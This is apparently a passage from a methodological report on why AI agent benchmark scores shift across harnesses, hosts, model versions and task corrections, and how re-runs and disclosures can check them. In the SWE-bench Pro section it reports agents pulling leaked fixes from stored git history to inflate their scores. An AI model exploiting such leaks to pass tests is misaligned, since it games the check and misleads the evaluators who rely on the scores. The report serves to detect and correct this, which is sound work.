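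Yao and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing harnesses on some tasks and testing them on others. Picking a separate harness for each model instead of one for all ten raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The average score, which includes partial credit, changed by no more than 0.14 points. *When Agents Fail* tested whether a harness chosen for two models also suits a third. OpenCode was chosen each time, and it was the best harness for two of the three models left out.

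A well-chosen standard harness therefore seems to lower most models' scores only slightly, at least on the tasks in these studies. Mini-SWE-agent is a reasonable choice for coding. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three other harnesses on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the twelve combinations was significantly better than mini-SWE-agent with the same model, and five were significantly worse.

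For ranking models, one standard harness is a sensible default, as long as it works properly with every model. When two models have close scores, or their order matters for a decision, the evaluator should repeat the comparison in at least one other harness. A company choosing a coding assistant will use the model inside a particular product, so the score in that product matters more to it than the score in a standard harness.

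## What changes when the same evaluation is run months later?

A team that repeats an agent evaluation after several months may get a different score, or none, even if it hasn't changed its own code. The provider may have pointed the model's name to a newer version, changed how its servers run the model, or withdrawn the model. The benchmark's makers may have corrected some tasks, and the software and websites that the tasks rely on may have changed. On Terminal-Bench, corrections to 28 of the 89 tasks raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points. The original confidence interval doesn't account for such changes, because they happened after the original runs.

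### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version. Google's auto-updated aliases for its Gemini models always point to the latest stable version, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. OpenAI's chat-latest alias points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an update to the alias on 24 June 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on 7 October. An evaluator who called chat-latest in May and again in November would have tested two versions under the same name.

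An undated Claude model name can be either an alias or a snapshot. In 2025, Claude snapshots had dates in their names, and Anthropic moved the undated aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, according to its *Models overview*. Since Claude 4.6, the snapshots themselves have had undated names, such as claude-opus-4-6. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic guarantees that the model behind such a name stays the same for the name's lifetime, but the guarantee excludes aliases for earlier models, such as claude-opus-4-5.

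### Retirement dates

Even a model snapshot can be run only while the provider offers it. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list, as of late 2026.

| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
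| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |

Requests to a model fail after its retirement date. Using a snapshot instead of an alias doesn't postpone this, since OpenAI will shut down gpt-5 and its snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on the same day. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews.

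These retirement dates already affect published research. Mehta's study of how often agents repeat the same actions used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The Claude part has been impossible to re-run through Anthropic's own interface since 30 November 2026, and the GPT-5 part will be impossible to re-run through OpenAI's standard interface from 11 December. Some access may remain, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, and OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

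The model that grades a benchmark can also become unavailable. *MM-ToolSandBox* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade trials, so a team that can no longer access that model has to choose another grader. The benchmark's own tests showed that changing only the grader can shift a score by about 5 to 10 points.

Providers also withdraw settings and tools. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026. Earlier versions still accept it for Claude 4.6 but return an error for any non-default temperature on Claude 4.7 or later models. An evaluator can therefore repeat a temperature-0 test of Claude Opus 4.6 only through an older API version. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool and its storage for customers' prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A team that kept its prompts or grading rules only there would lose part of its evaluation.

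### What a fixed model name leaves open

A snapshot's name identifies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the output also depends on the software that runs the model, the precision of the arithmetic and the default settings. For example, a host can save memory by quantizing the weights (storing each one with fewer bits), which makes the model's calculations less exact. If a developer has released the weights publicly, many companies may host the same model in different ways.

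Epoch AI compared hosts by running several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a test with 198 multiple-choice science questions. It averaged four runs per host and kept everything else the same. For every model, scores differed between hosts, and Epoch AI found several causes:

- Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers.
- Some applied a lower limit on the length of the output than they advertised.
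- Some rejected requests because too many had arrived at once.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from the service that passed on the requests. As a result, gpt-oss 120B performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so some of the differences reflect unreliable service rather than worse answers. But an agent benchmark that treats errors as failures would produce the same differences.

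Hosts served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that new models often launch with serving bugs that developers and hosts later fix. The same weights could therefore score higher a few months after release, and a reader might mistake the increase for a better harness.

The format of the requests also affects scores. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts support. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. These are the developers' own figures, and MiniMax's is unusually large.

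The evaluator's code doesn't specify every setting. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't set a reasoning effort, so the hosts used each model's default, which was the highest setting for both GLM models. If a host later lowered the default, the same code would test a different agent. The researchers fixed the model names and harness versions, but the hosts chose which build of each model to run, and the researchers have no record of which builds were used. When they compared GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.3 Flash, they ran the two models on consecutive days, which left little time for the service to change.

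Open weights therefore help most when evaluators run the model themselves. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make different decisions about people whose names suggest a different race or gender. It used three hosted models, listed in the results only as Haiku, Sonnet and Fable. Anthropic offered three versions of Sonnet in December 2026, so the name "Sonnet" isn't enough to identify the model. The software that sent the requests also had no seed option and set the temperature automatically.

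The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran on a local server at temperature 0. Morla and colleagues recorded a digest of its weights, a short code computed from the files, so others can check that they have the same model. They describe it as the only one of the four that a third party can reproduce bit for bit. Anyone trying this should also use the same serving software and hardware, because either can change the rounding. For the hosted models, the researchers promise only that others can recalculate every result from the saved decisions, not that the models would make the same decisions again.

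### Faster or slower servers

A provider can also change a score by serving the same model at a different speed. Most agent benchmarks limit the time for each task, and a slow model may run out of time on a task it could otherwise solve. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* that a ten-minute trial at 150 tokens per second could take an hour at 30. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they multiplied the usual time limits by 2 for their 8-billion-parameter models and by 16 for their 32-billion-parameter models, up to two hours.

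Time limits have a large effect on Terminal-Bench scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed trials on version 2.1 had reached the time limit. With the usual limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2, but allowing up to 32 times as long removed most of this gap. The paper didn't test how scores change when a provider's servers speed up or slow down, but they are likely to be sensitive to server speed because so many trials run out of time.

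### How corrections changed Terminal-Bench scores

People and language models reviewed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks before release, and its developers also tested whether agents could cheat. Within months, the benchmark had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues then built an audit process that combines these reports with records of agents' attempts. One agent collects the evidence for each task, another diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, and a third checks the proposal and runs the reference solution, which should always pass. The benchmark's maintainers decide which repairs to accept.

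The maintainers repaired 28 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault:

| Fault | Tasks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between instructions and tests | 16 | The tests reject valid solutions or check unstated requirements |
| Drift | 12 | Packages, websites or other outside resources changed after release |
| Environment | 8 | The task has too little time, memory or processing power, or its setup is faulty |

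The audit was more useful for sorting the tasks than for making final decisions about them. It flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired, but also 15 that they left alone. This comparison overstates the audit's accuracy, because the audit had helped the maintainers choose the repairs.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Some scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the two weakest agents scored lower on version 2.1. The repairs helped strong agents more because 19 of the 28 tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when the tests are fair.

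Averaged over all agents, the changes on the 28 tasks add about 4.2 points to the overall benchmark score, and five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. On polyglot-c-py, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%, and on the other four it rose by between 51 and 64 points. Agents had often been solving these five tasks correctly, but the tests rejected their solutions. Many of the changes on the remaining tasks are small enough to be run-to-run noise.

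The ranking changed much less than the scores. The Spearman rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 out of a possible 1, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. If d is the number of places an agent moves and n is the number of agents, the formula is:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code moved up three places, and no agent moved further.

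The correlation is high partly because the agents differ so much in ability. They include both Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, and GPT-5.5, and a few repaired tasks can't reverse a gap that wide. Agents with similar scores can still change places. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing all its flagged tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 moved several of the leading entries by three or more places. ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to fifth, even though its score rose from 81.8% to 88.2%.

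Raoof and colleagues had been using version 2.0 when version 2.1 came out, so they tested one model on both. Qwen3.5-27B scored 40.1% on version 2.0 and 43.1% on version 2.1, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gain is about ± 4.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Re-running every model would have cost too much, so they kept version 2.0 for the whole paper, which keeps its comparisons consistent. However, the result for one mid-sized model doesn't show what stronger models would have gained.

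Two teams can also correct the same benchmark differently. Before version 2.1 appeared, the AI company Z.ai released its own corrected copy of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reported that its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. When a task's instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to describe what the tests check, which may give away part of the solution. Version 2.1 more often changes the tests to accept any correct solution. Z.ai also adapted the tasks to Claude Code, whereas version 2.1 has no harness-specific changes. A score on "corrected Terminal-Bench 2.0" could therefore come from either version.

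Benchmarks other than Terminal-Bench have faulty tasks too. Buchanan and colleagues also audited 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 other benchmarks. The Harbor team checked all 34 by hand and confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 that the audit had flagged. It also found faults that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) measured the effect of corrections to a benchmark of office tasks by testing GPT-4 on the old and new versions. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, although the corrections affected the scoring of only about 14% of tasks. Without this test, a reader could have attributed an 8-point rise between 2024 and 2026 to better models.

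### Rerun, regrade or reuse

With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench introduced a numbering rule that tells evaluators what to do with their old results:

| Part of the number that changes | What the makers changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools, data or computing resources | Evaluators must rerun the agents |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Evaluators can regrade the old trials |
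| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, unreliable reference solutions or unpinned dependencies | Evaluators can reuse the scores |

The rule doesn't apply to earlier version numbers. Version 2.1 changed instructions, time limits and memory, so under the rule it would have needed a new first number. Because of these changes, evaluators can't get version 2.1 scores by regrading their version 2.0 trials.

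Regrading costs much less than rerunning, but it is possible only if the evaluator saved each agent's output. It can also change a comparison a lot. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 reference answers in a set of 300 tax cases and regraded the models' saved answers. Claude Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4.

Version 4.0 required a rerun. The makers repaired 19 tasks and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely reach. They removed the two tasks that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to do, two with publicly available solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Removing a task that a model refuses raises that model's score and removing one that it always solves lowers it, so the same agent's score could move in either direction between versions 3.0 and 4.0.

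### Containers, packages and websites

A benchmark's environment can change even when its version number doesn't. Benchmarks usually store each task's software as a container image, a package of the files needed to run it. An image's tag is a readable label, such as python:3.11, that the publisher can move to a newer image, much as a provider can move a model alias. Its digest is a code calculated from the image's contents, so it changes whenever they do. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering every release of a benchmark, fixing each task with a digest and publishing a record of all changes.

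A digest covers only what is inside the image. If the agent or the tests download a package during the trial, they may get whichever version is current that day. To prevent this, the makers can include the package in the image or specify its exact version.

Re-running the reference solutions before a new evaluation is a good way to look for drift. When Buchanan and colleagues asked cheaper language models to identify drift from the evidence about each task, the models often disagreed. A reference solution that used to pass and now fails is much clearer evidence of drift. But re-running a reference solution only reveals changes that affect it, and an agent may depend on packages that the solution doesn't use.

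Drift had little effect on Terminal-Bench scores. Eight of the 12 tasks with drift had no other fault, and their average pass rate fell from 45% to 40% after the repairs. In six of the eight, the makers had to repair the reference solution, but agents could often work around the changed packages. The largest drop was on overfull-hbox, from 53% to 37%. A failed environment build had left that task's grader without the correct answer to compare against, so the grader had accepted wrong solutions. Drift can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. The gains of up to 12 points came mainly from fixing tests that had rejected valid solutions since the benchmark's release.

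Websites are harder to freeze than packages because the evaluator doesn't control them. A page may change, disappear or start to block automated visitors. Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search in October 2025. Repeating the test today with the same models would mean searching a different web. Such a test can also become easier over time. Epoch AI warns that agents sometimes find the original dataset or sites that have copied parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites.

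Some benchmarks, such as WebArena, avoid the problem of changing websites by hosting their own. This makes the tasks repeatable but less realistic, since agents in actual use encounter sites that change. When a test needs the live web, evaluators can run all the agents they want to compare during the same days, so that the sites are roughly the same for each agent. A new agent's score from six months later isn't directly comparable with those scores.

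### Finding the cause of a changed score

An evaluator has to check that a change in score is larger than run-to-run noise before looking for its cause. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same prompts at temperature 0. The model wrote each fix in a single response, with up to two retries if its edits didn't apply. It solved 25 tasks the first time and 23 the second, and the outcome changed on six tasks. Sam-Bodden attributes the changes to randomness in the provider's servers, which is plausible because the name claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a fixed snapshot. But a small change in how the provider served the model could also have produced these scores.

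If the change is larger than noise, the evaluator can look for its cause by keeping one component fixed, as *WorkBench Revisited* did with GPT-4. Hosted models are eventually withdrawn, so a stored open-weight model can be used for longer. The evaluator saves the model, its serving software and the harness, then runs this fixed agent alongside each new evaluation. If the fixed agent's score changes on the same kind of machine, the tasks or their environment have probably changed. Detecting such a change takes as many runs at each date as detecting an equally large difference between two agents.

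The fixed agent should be about as capable as the agents under test. The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 lowered the scores of the two weakest agents but raised others by up to 12 points, so a weak fixed agent's results could have been misleading about how the repairs affected stronger agents.

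## How often do independent re-runs match published scores?

When outsiders re-run a well-known model's evaluation, their score is usually within a few points of the published one. In a comparison of 66 published scores, 55 of the new scores were within 4 points, and the other 11 were more than 4 points higher. Some re-runs elsewhere have produced much lower scores. For one open-weight model with a published score of 62%, outside researchers measured 44% and couldn't find the reason. Many other evaluations can't be re-run because they cost too much or because the model, the harness or the tasks aren't available.

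### What counts as a match

One way to compare a re-run with a published result is to check whether the new score falls inside the published 95% interval. If the second study is as precise as the first and draws new tasks, its score will fall inside about 83% of the time. But re-runs normally use the same tasks, so the two scores can differ only because of random variation between runs or changes in the setup.

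The share of re-runs that pass this test then depends on what the published interval covers. Suppose an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and nothing in the setup changes:

- If the interval covers both task noise and run noise, as the ± 4.0 points for 350 of 500 tasks does, a single re-run falls inside it 94% of the time.
- If the interval covers only the noise in one run (± 2.9 points), a single re-run falls inside it 83% of the time.
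- If the interval covers only the run noise in an average of five runs (± 1.3 points), a single re-run falls inside it 58% of the time.

A laboratory that averages five runs of an agent would thus appear to fail more often than one that tests it only once, even though the averaged score is more accurate. A better check is an interval for the gap between the two scores, calculated as in a comparison of two agents. When the tasks are the same, that interval should reflect only run noise. In this example, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 4.2 points between two single runs and 1.9 points between two averages of five runs.

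A gap within that range doesn't prove that nothing changed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* reports re-running an unchanged agent on the same τ²-bench retail tasks three days after the first test. The difference in success was 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from −6.98 to 7.27. The standard error was therefore about 3.6 points, so the exact tie was luck, and the result is compatible with a real shift of 6 or 7 points. The researchers treat differences of a few points on these tasks as run-to-run variation, even when the 95% interval excludes zero.

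A re-run clearly succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two scores lies within a margin chosen in advance. The τ²-bench repeat would be inconclusive under the 5-point margin that Liu and Han used for harnesses, even though its two scores were identical, because the interval extends beyond that margin.

Raoof and colleagues evaluated one of their own models twice on every benchmark they used. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with 50 tasks. The researchers attributed the larger gap to the small number of tasks. That benchmark also gives agents live search tools, whose results can change between evaluations. An outside team can't expect its scores to match the published ones more closely than these two runs matched each other.

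### 66 published scores in a new harness

In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models in their own harness, Simple Strands Agent (SSA). They ran each model five times on one to three of four benchmarks, for about 154,000 trials, including some repeats under different limits. For 66 model-benchmark pairs, they could compare their result with a published score, usually the developer's. The table shows how often the published score fell inside SSA's 95% interval and the median gap between the two scores.

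| Benchmark | SSA's margin of error | Published score inside | SSA higher | SSA lower | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | ± 1.2 to 2.1 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | ± 1.3 to 1.6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | ± 4.0 to 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Deep-SWE | ± 3.4 to 4.1 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2.3 points |
| Total | | 44 | 17 | 5 | |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that SSA reproduces or exceeds the published score in 61 of 66 cases. This is good evidence that developers' scores don't depend on a secret harness that nobody else could equal. But a much higher score also fails to replicate the published number, and counting those cases as mismatches lowers the match rate to 44 of 66, or two thirds. If the intervals were well calibrated and the setups were identical, chance would put only about three of the 66 outside their intervals.

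Differences in setup are expected because this was a replication, not a re-run. SSA has its own tools and prompts, and its settings vary by model and benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ran with maximum reasoning effort on SWE-bench Pro, high effort on SWE-bench Verified and no extended reasoning on Terminal-Bench. A match therefore shows that the model can reach the score in another good harness, but it doesn't confirm that the developer's code produces that score. If the researchers picked any of these settings after seeing scores on the same tasks, the match rate is somewhat inflated.

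Some matches depend on knowing what limits the developer used. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored 62.7% with the benchmark's time and memory limits, close to the published 62.2%. Without the limits it scored 74.6%.

### Are the intervals the right width?

SSA's intervals treat every trial as independent, so the interval for SWE-bench Verified uses 2,500 results from 500 tasks. Like other pooled intervals, they are therefore too wide for a comparison on the same tasks. They also omit the run-to-run noise in the published score, which has the opposite effect of making them too narrow.

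The paper's pass@1 and pass@2 scores allow a better calculation of run noise. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, its chance of at least one success in two trials is 1 − (1 − p)², or p + p(1 − p). Pass@2 minus pass@1 is therefore the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, which is the variance from run noise in a single trial.

For Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, pass@2 was 82.54% and pass@1 was 80.80%, so this variance is 0.0174. The standard deviation is √(0.0174/500), or 0.6 points, for a single run and 0.3 points for the average of five. If the published score came from one run, the gap could reach ± 1.3 points by chance, which is close to the paper's ± 1.5. If the published score was also an average of five runs, the range would be ± 0.7, and some of the 44 results counted as matches might be real differences.

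The five shortfalls range from 2.0 to 3.8 points. By the same calculation, two of them would be within noise if each published score came from a single run, though one only barely.

Whether a re-run matches the published score also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench and GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-bench Pro both scored 2.5 points below their published figures, but only the Terminal-Bench result counts as a match, because its confidence interval is wider.

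### Leaked fixes in SWE-bench Pro

Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-bench Pro. Its public containers show each project as it was before the fix, but the stored git history still includes later changes, among them the fix itself, so an agent can find the answer with ordinary git commands. Gupta and colleagues deleted the later history and tested the models again. The table shows all nine models whose published score had been outside SSA's interval.

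| Model | Published | SSA, original containers | SSA, later history deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.0% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.8% | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 44.3% | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.5% | 51.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 49.5% | 46.7% | 45.2% |
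| Qwen3.5 27B | 51.2% | 47.4% | 47.7% |

The leak explains much of the excess in the first five rows. With the history deleted, three of these models match their published scores within a margin of about ±1.6 points. Claude Opus 4.5 stays slightly above its published score, and Claude Opus 4.6 drops below.

The leak doesn't explain the last four rows as easily, because SSA ran in the same flawed containers and still scored lower than the developers. It could be the cause only if the developers' agents found more of the leaked fixes than SSA did. A small change in the prompt could have that effect. When the researchers told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the git history before editing any file, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. But they don't show that anything like this happened in the developers' tests. Ordinary differences between harnesses could also produce gaps of 2 to 4 points.

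An exact re-run with the developer's code and the same containers would have been less informative here. The agent would have found the same leaked fixes and got the same inflated score, which would have looked like a successful replication.

### OpenSWE's missing 18 points

OpenSWE-32B is a coding model whose developers published its weights and a score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Raoof and colleagues downloaded the model and measured 44.0%. They used the same temperature, context length (128,000 tokens) and step limit (300), and a harness configuration that the developers had sent them. The developers had not released the harness itself, so the researchers couldn't be sure every detail matched.

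They also tested only 100 of the 500 tasks, and they caution that this explains part of the gap. It probably explains only a small part. The score on a random sample of 100 tasks would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, and the gap is 18.4 points. For every other model in their results, the score on the 100 tasks was within 5 points of the score on all 500.

The remaining possible causes are the harness, the serving setup or an error on either side. The researchers haven't identified the cause, and they left the model out of their main comparison. Their result is weak evidence that the published score is wrong, because a poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can lower an agent's score by far more than 18 points. But it shows that a team with the model's weights and the developers' help may still be unable to confirm a score.

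### Checks on simpler tests

Multiple-choice tests are easier for outsiders to repeat than agent benchmarks because they need no tools or environment. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with the scores the developers had reported or endorsed. None of the differences was significant, and the developers' scores were only 0.7 points higher on average. However, the significance test could have missed a score overstated by 4 to 6 points. Its standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points were larger than necessary because they included noise from the choice of questions, although both sides used the same ones.

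Some discrepancies are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Run-to-run noise in a single run on the benchmark's 198 questions has a standard deviation of at most about 3.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI suspects the evaluation settings differed, but says evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Agent evaluations have many more settings that could differ.

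### What makes re-runs difficult

Cost is the first obstacle to independent re-runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports running 16 combinations of model and harness three times each on 6,627 tasks. These roughly 318,000 trials used 226 billion tokens and cost more than $300,000, or about 710,000 tokens and 94 cents per trial. At that price, five runs of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $2,400, and the 36 runs needed to detect a 1-point difference reliably would cost about $17,000 for each agent. The average includes cheap models and short question-answering tasks, so long coding tasks with a leading model can cost considerably more.

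Customer-service tasks use fewer tokens. On the τ²-bench retail tasks, the memory-equipped agent used about 84,000 tokens per trial, so four trials on each of 86 tasks come to about 29 million tokens. The dollar cost is unknown because the researchers' software recorded a cost of zero for every trial.

A larger budget doesn't help when a necessary part of the evaluation is unavailable. Anthropic's own interface no longer offers Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the 66-score comparison. Epoch AI can't run models that developers use only internally, so it has no results of its own for them. Private tasks cause a similar problem. For FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, Epoch AI shows the models' answers to only 10 public questions.

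A re-run can also differ from the published score because of the machine it runs on. When Gupta and colleagues ran SWE-bench Pro on Amazon's container service, 3 of the 731 tasks failed every time because of how the service is set up, which lowered every model's maximum score by 0.4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, they found two tasks that failed even when the agent's fix was correct.

Moving a benchmark to new software can break tasks too. The Harbor team converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and tested the conversions by running the same agent on the original and converted versions. Human reviewers later found that in four converted GAIA2 tasks, the software never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every trial ran out of time whatever the agent did. Anyone using this version to check a published GAIA2 score would have counted these conversion faults as agent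 failures.

### What outsiders can check without a re-run

Outsiders can regrade an agent's saved work without calling the model. This is easiest with SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, where the saved work is a file of code changes. Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the container the agent worked in, so regrading requires a copy of the container's final state.

Transcripts allow other checks. The Harbor team released the full transcripts of its large evaluation, and Epoch AI publishes the model's outputs and the scoring of each answer for most of its tests. With these, anyone can recount the successes, calculate an interval that correctly accounts for repeated trials, and look for cheating. Gupta and colleagues searched their SWE-bench Pro transcripts for successful trials in which the agent had displayed the exact change that fixed the bug. They found such trials on 5.3% of tasks for GPT-5.4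 and 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are minimum figures, because an agent can also learn the fix from other parts of the repository's history. Deleting the later history lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points.

The same paper gives Claude Opus 5's score on SWE-bench Verified as 96.60% ± 1.85. With 2,500 trials, the pooled formula that fits most of the other rows in the results table gives ± 0.7, so the published margin may be a mistake. This doesn't change the number of matches, because the published score of 96.0% is inside both intervals.

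Recounting the recorded trials shows whether they support the published score, but not whether new trials would succeed as often or whether the evaluators left out some runs. Checking that requires running the agent again, which is most likely to be possible years later with open-weight models. Gupta and colleagues list the exact command they used to serve each of their open-weight models. An outsider who reproduces those models' scores confirms that the harness and the benchmark still work as described, even if the hosted models in the same paper are no longer available.

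## What should a paper disclose so that others can check its result?

A paper should disclose enough for another team to run the same agent on the same tasks, and enough about its statistics for a reader to recalculate the interval. It should give the exact versions of the model, harness, tasks, grader and container, the number of trials per task, and the result of every trial, including crashed trials. An audit of eight well-known papers that introduced agent benchmarks found that none fully identified the software environment or reported the cost of running the agents. Evaluators can't control everything that affects a score, so a paper should also state what they couldn't hold constant.

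### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what appeared to be the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the official harness's version label had changed in the meantime.

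They then audited twelve papers for *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. Eight had introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA. The other four had introduced static tests, such as MMLU and HumanEval, in which a model answers without an environment to act on. The audit covered five fields:

- **Benchmark identity:** the version, the subset of tasks and the grader
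- **Harness:** its version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and container
- **Inference settings:** the model, serving software, sampling settings, seed, run date and number of attempts
- **Cost:** tokens, tool calls, time and money
- **Failure breakdown:** how many trials failed for each reason, and on which tasks

Each paper got 1 point for each field it fully disclosed, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. Its overall score is the unweighted average of its points across the fields that apply. The harness field doesn't apply to static tests.

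| Field | Mean of 8 agent papers | Mean of 4 static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers gave a container digest, and several gave only a tag, which can be reassigned to a different image. None reported what the agents' trials cost, although AgentBench gave a rough number of model calls. AgentBench had the highest disclosure score of the eight papers, 0.70, partly because it includes a table that counts failures by type. SWE-bench scored 0.20.

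The agent papers' lower average comes from the identity, cost and failure fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field pulls it down, but by their own figures the average would fall slightly, to 0.36, without that field.

Uneven scoring also explains part of the cost gap. MBPP, a static programming test, got full marks for reporting its training computation. The SWE-bench paper reported its training computation too but got 0 because it left out the cost of running the models. Scoring MBPP by the same rule would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59.

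A single auditor scored each paper in one pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. Changing three of the agent papers' scores by half a point each would move their average by less than 0.04, so the gap of 0.28 doesn't depend on a few debatable scores.

The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because most date from 2023 or earlier and all of them introduced a benchmark. The audit didn't cover the many later papers that report new agents' scores on these benchmarks, and those papers may describe their harnesses better. The averages therefore describe only these twelve papers and can't be generalized to current practice. For two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had to work from the abstract and the project's code page.

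Every score of 0 came from an omission, and the audit found no false statements. This suggests that many authors leave details out because they aren't prompted to record them.

### The setup

The table lists what a paper needs to disclose about the agent and the test. A commit identifies one exact version of a program's code.

| What to disclose | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task list and how the authors chose any subset | Corrections to tasks change scores, and a subset may be easier than the whole |
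| Grader version, or the grading model and its prompt | Another grader may give a different verdict on the same work |
| Exact model identifier and run dates | An alias can point to another model later, and dates let readers check the provider's list of changes |
| Provider, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit | Hosts run the same weights differently, and defaults can change |
| Harness commit, system prompt, tools, context handling and stopping rule | The same model in another harness is a different agent |
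| Container digest, processor and memory limits, time limits and network access | Tight limits cause crashes, and open network access may let the agent find the answer |
| Trials per task and how the authors combined them | The best of five attempts scores higher than the average of five |
| Seeds and what each one controls | A seed may be only a label |
| Failed, repeated and excluded trials, and the rule for handling them | Dropping crashed trials can raise the score |
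| Tokens, share of input read from a cache, time, and money at dated prices | Others can judge whether they can afford a re-run and whether two agents had similar budgets |
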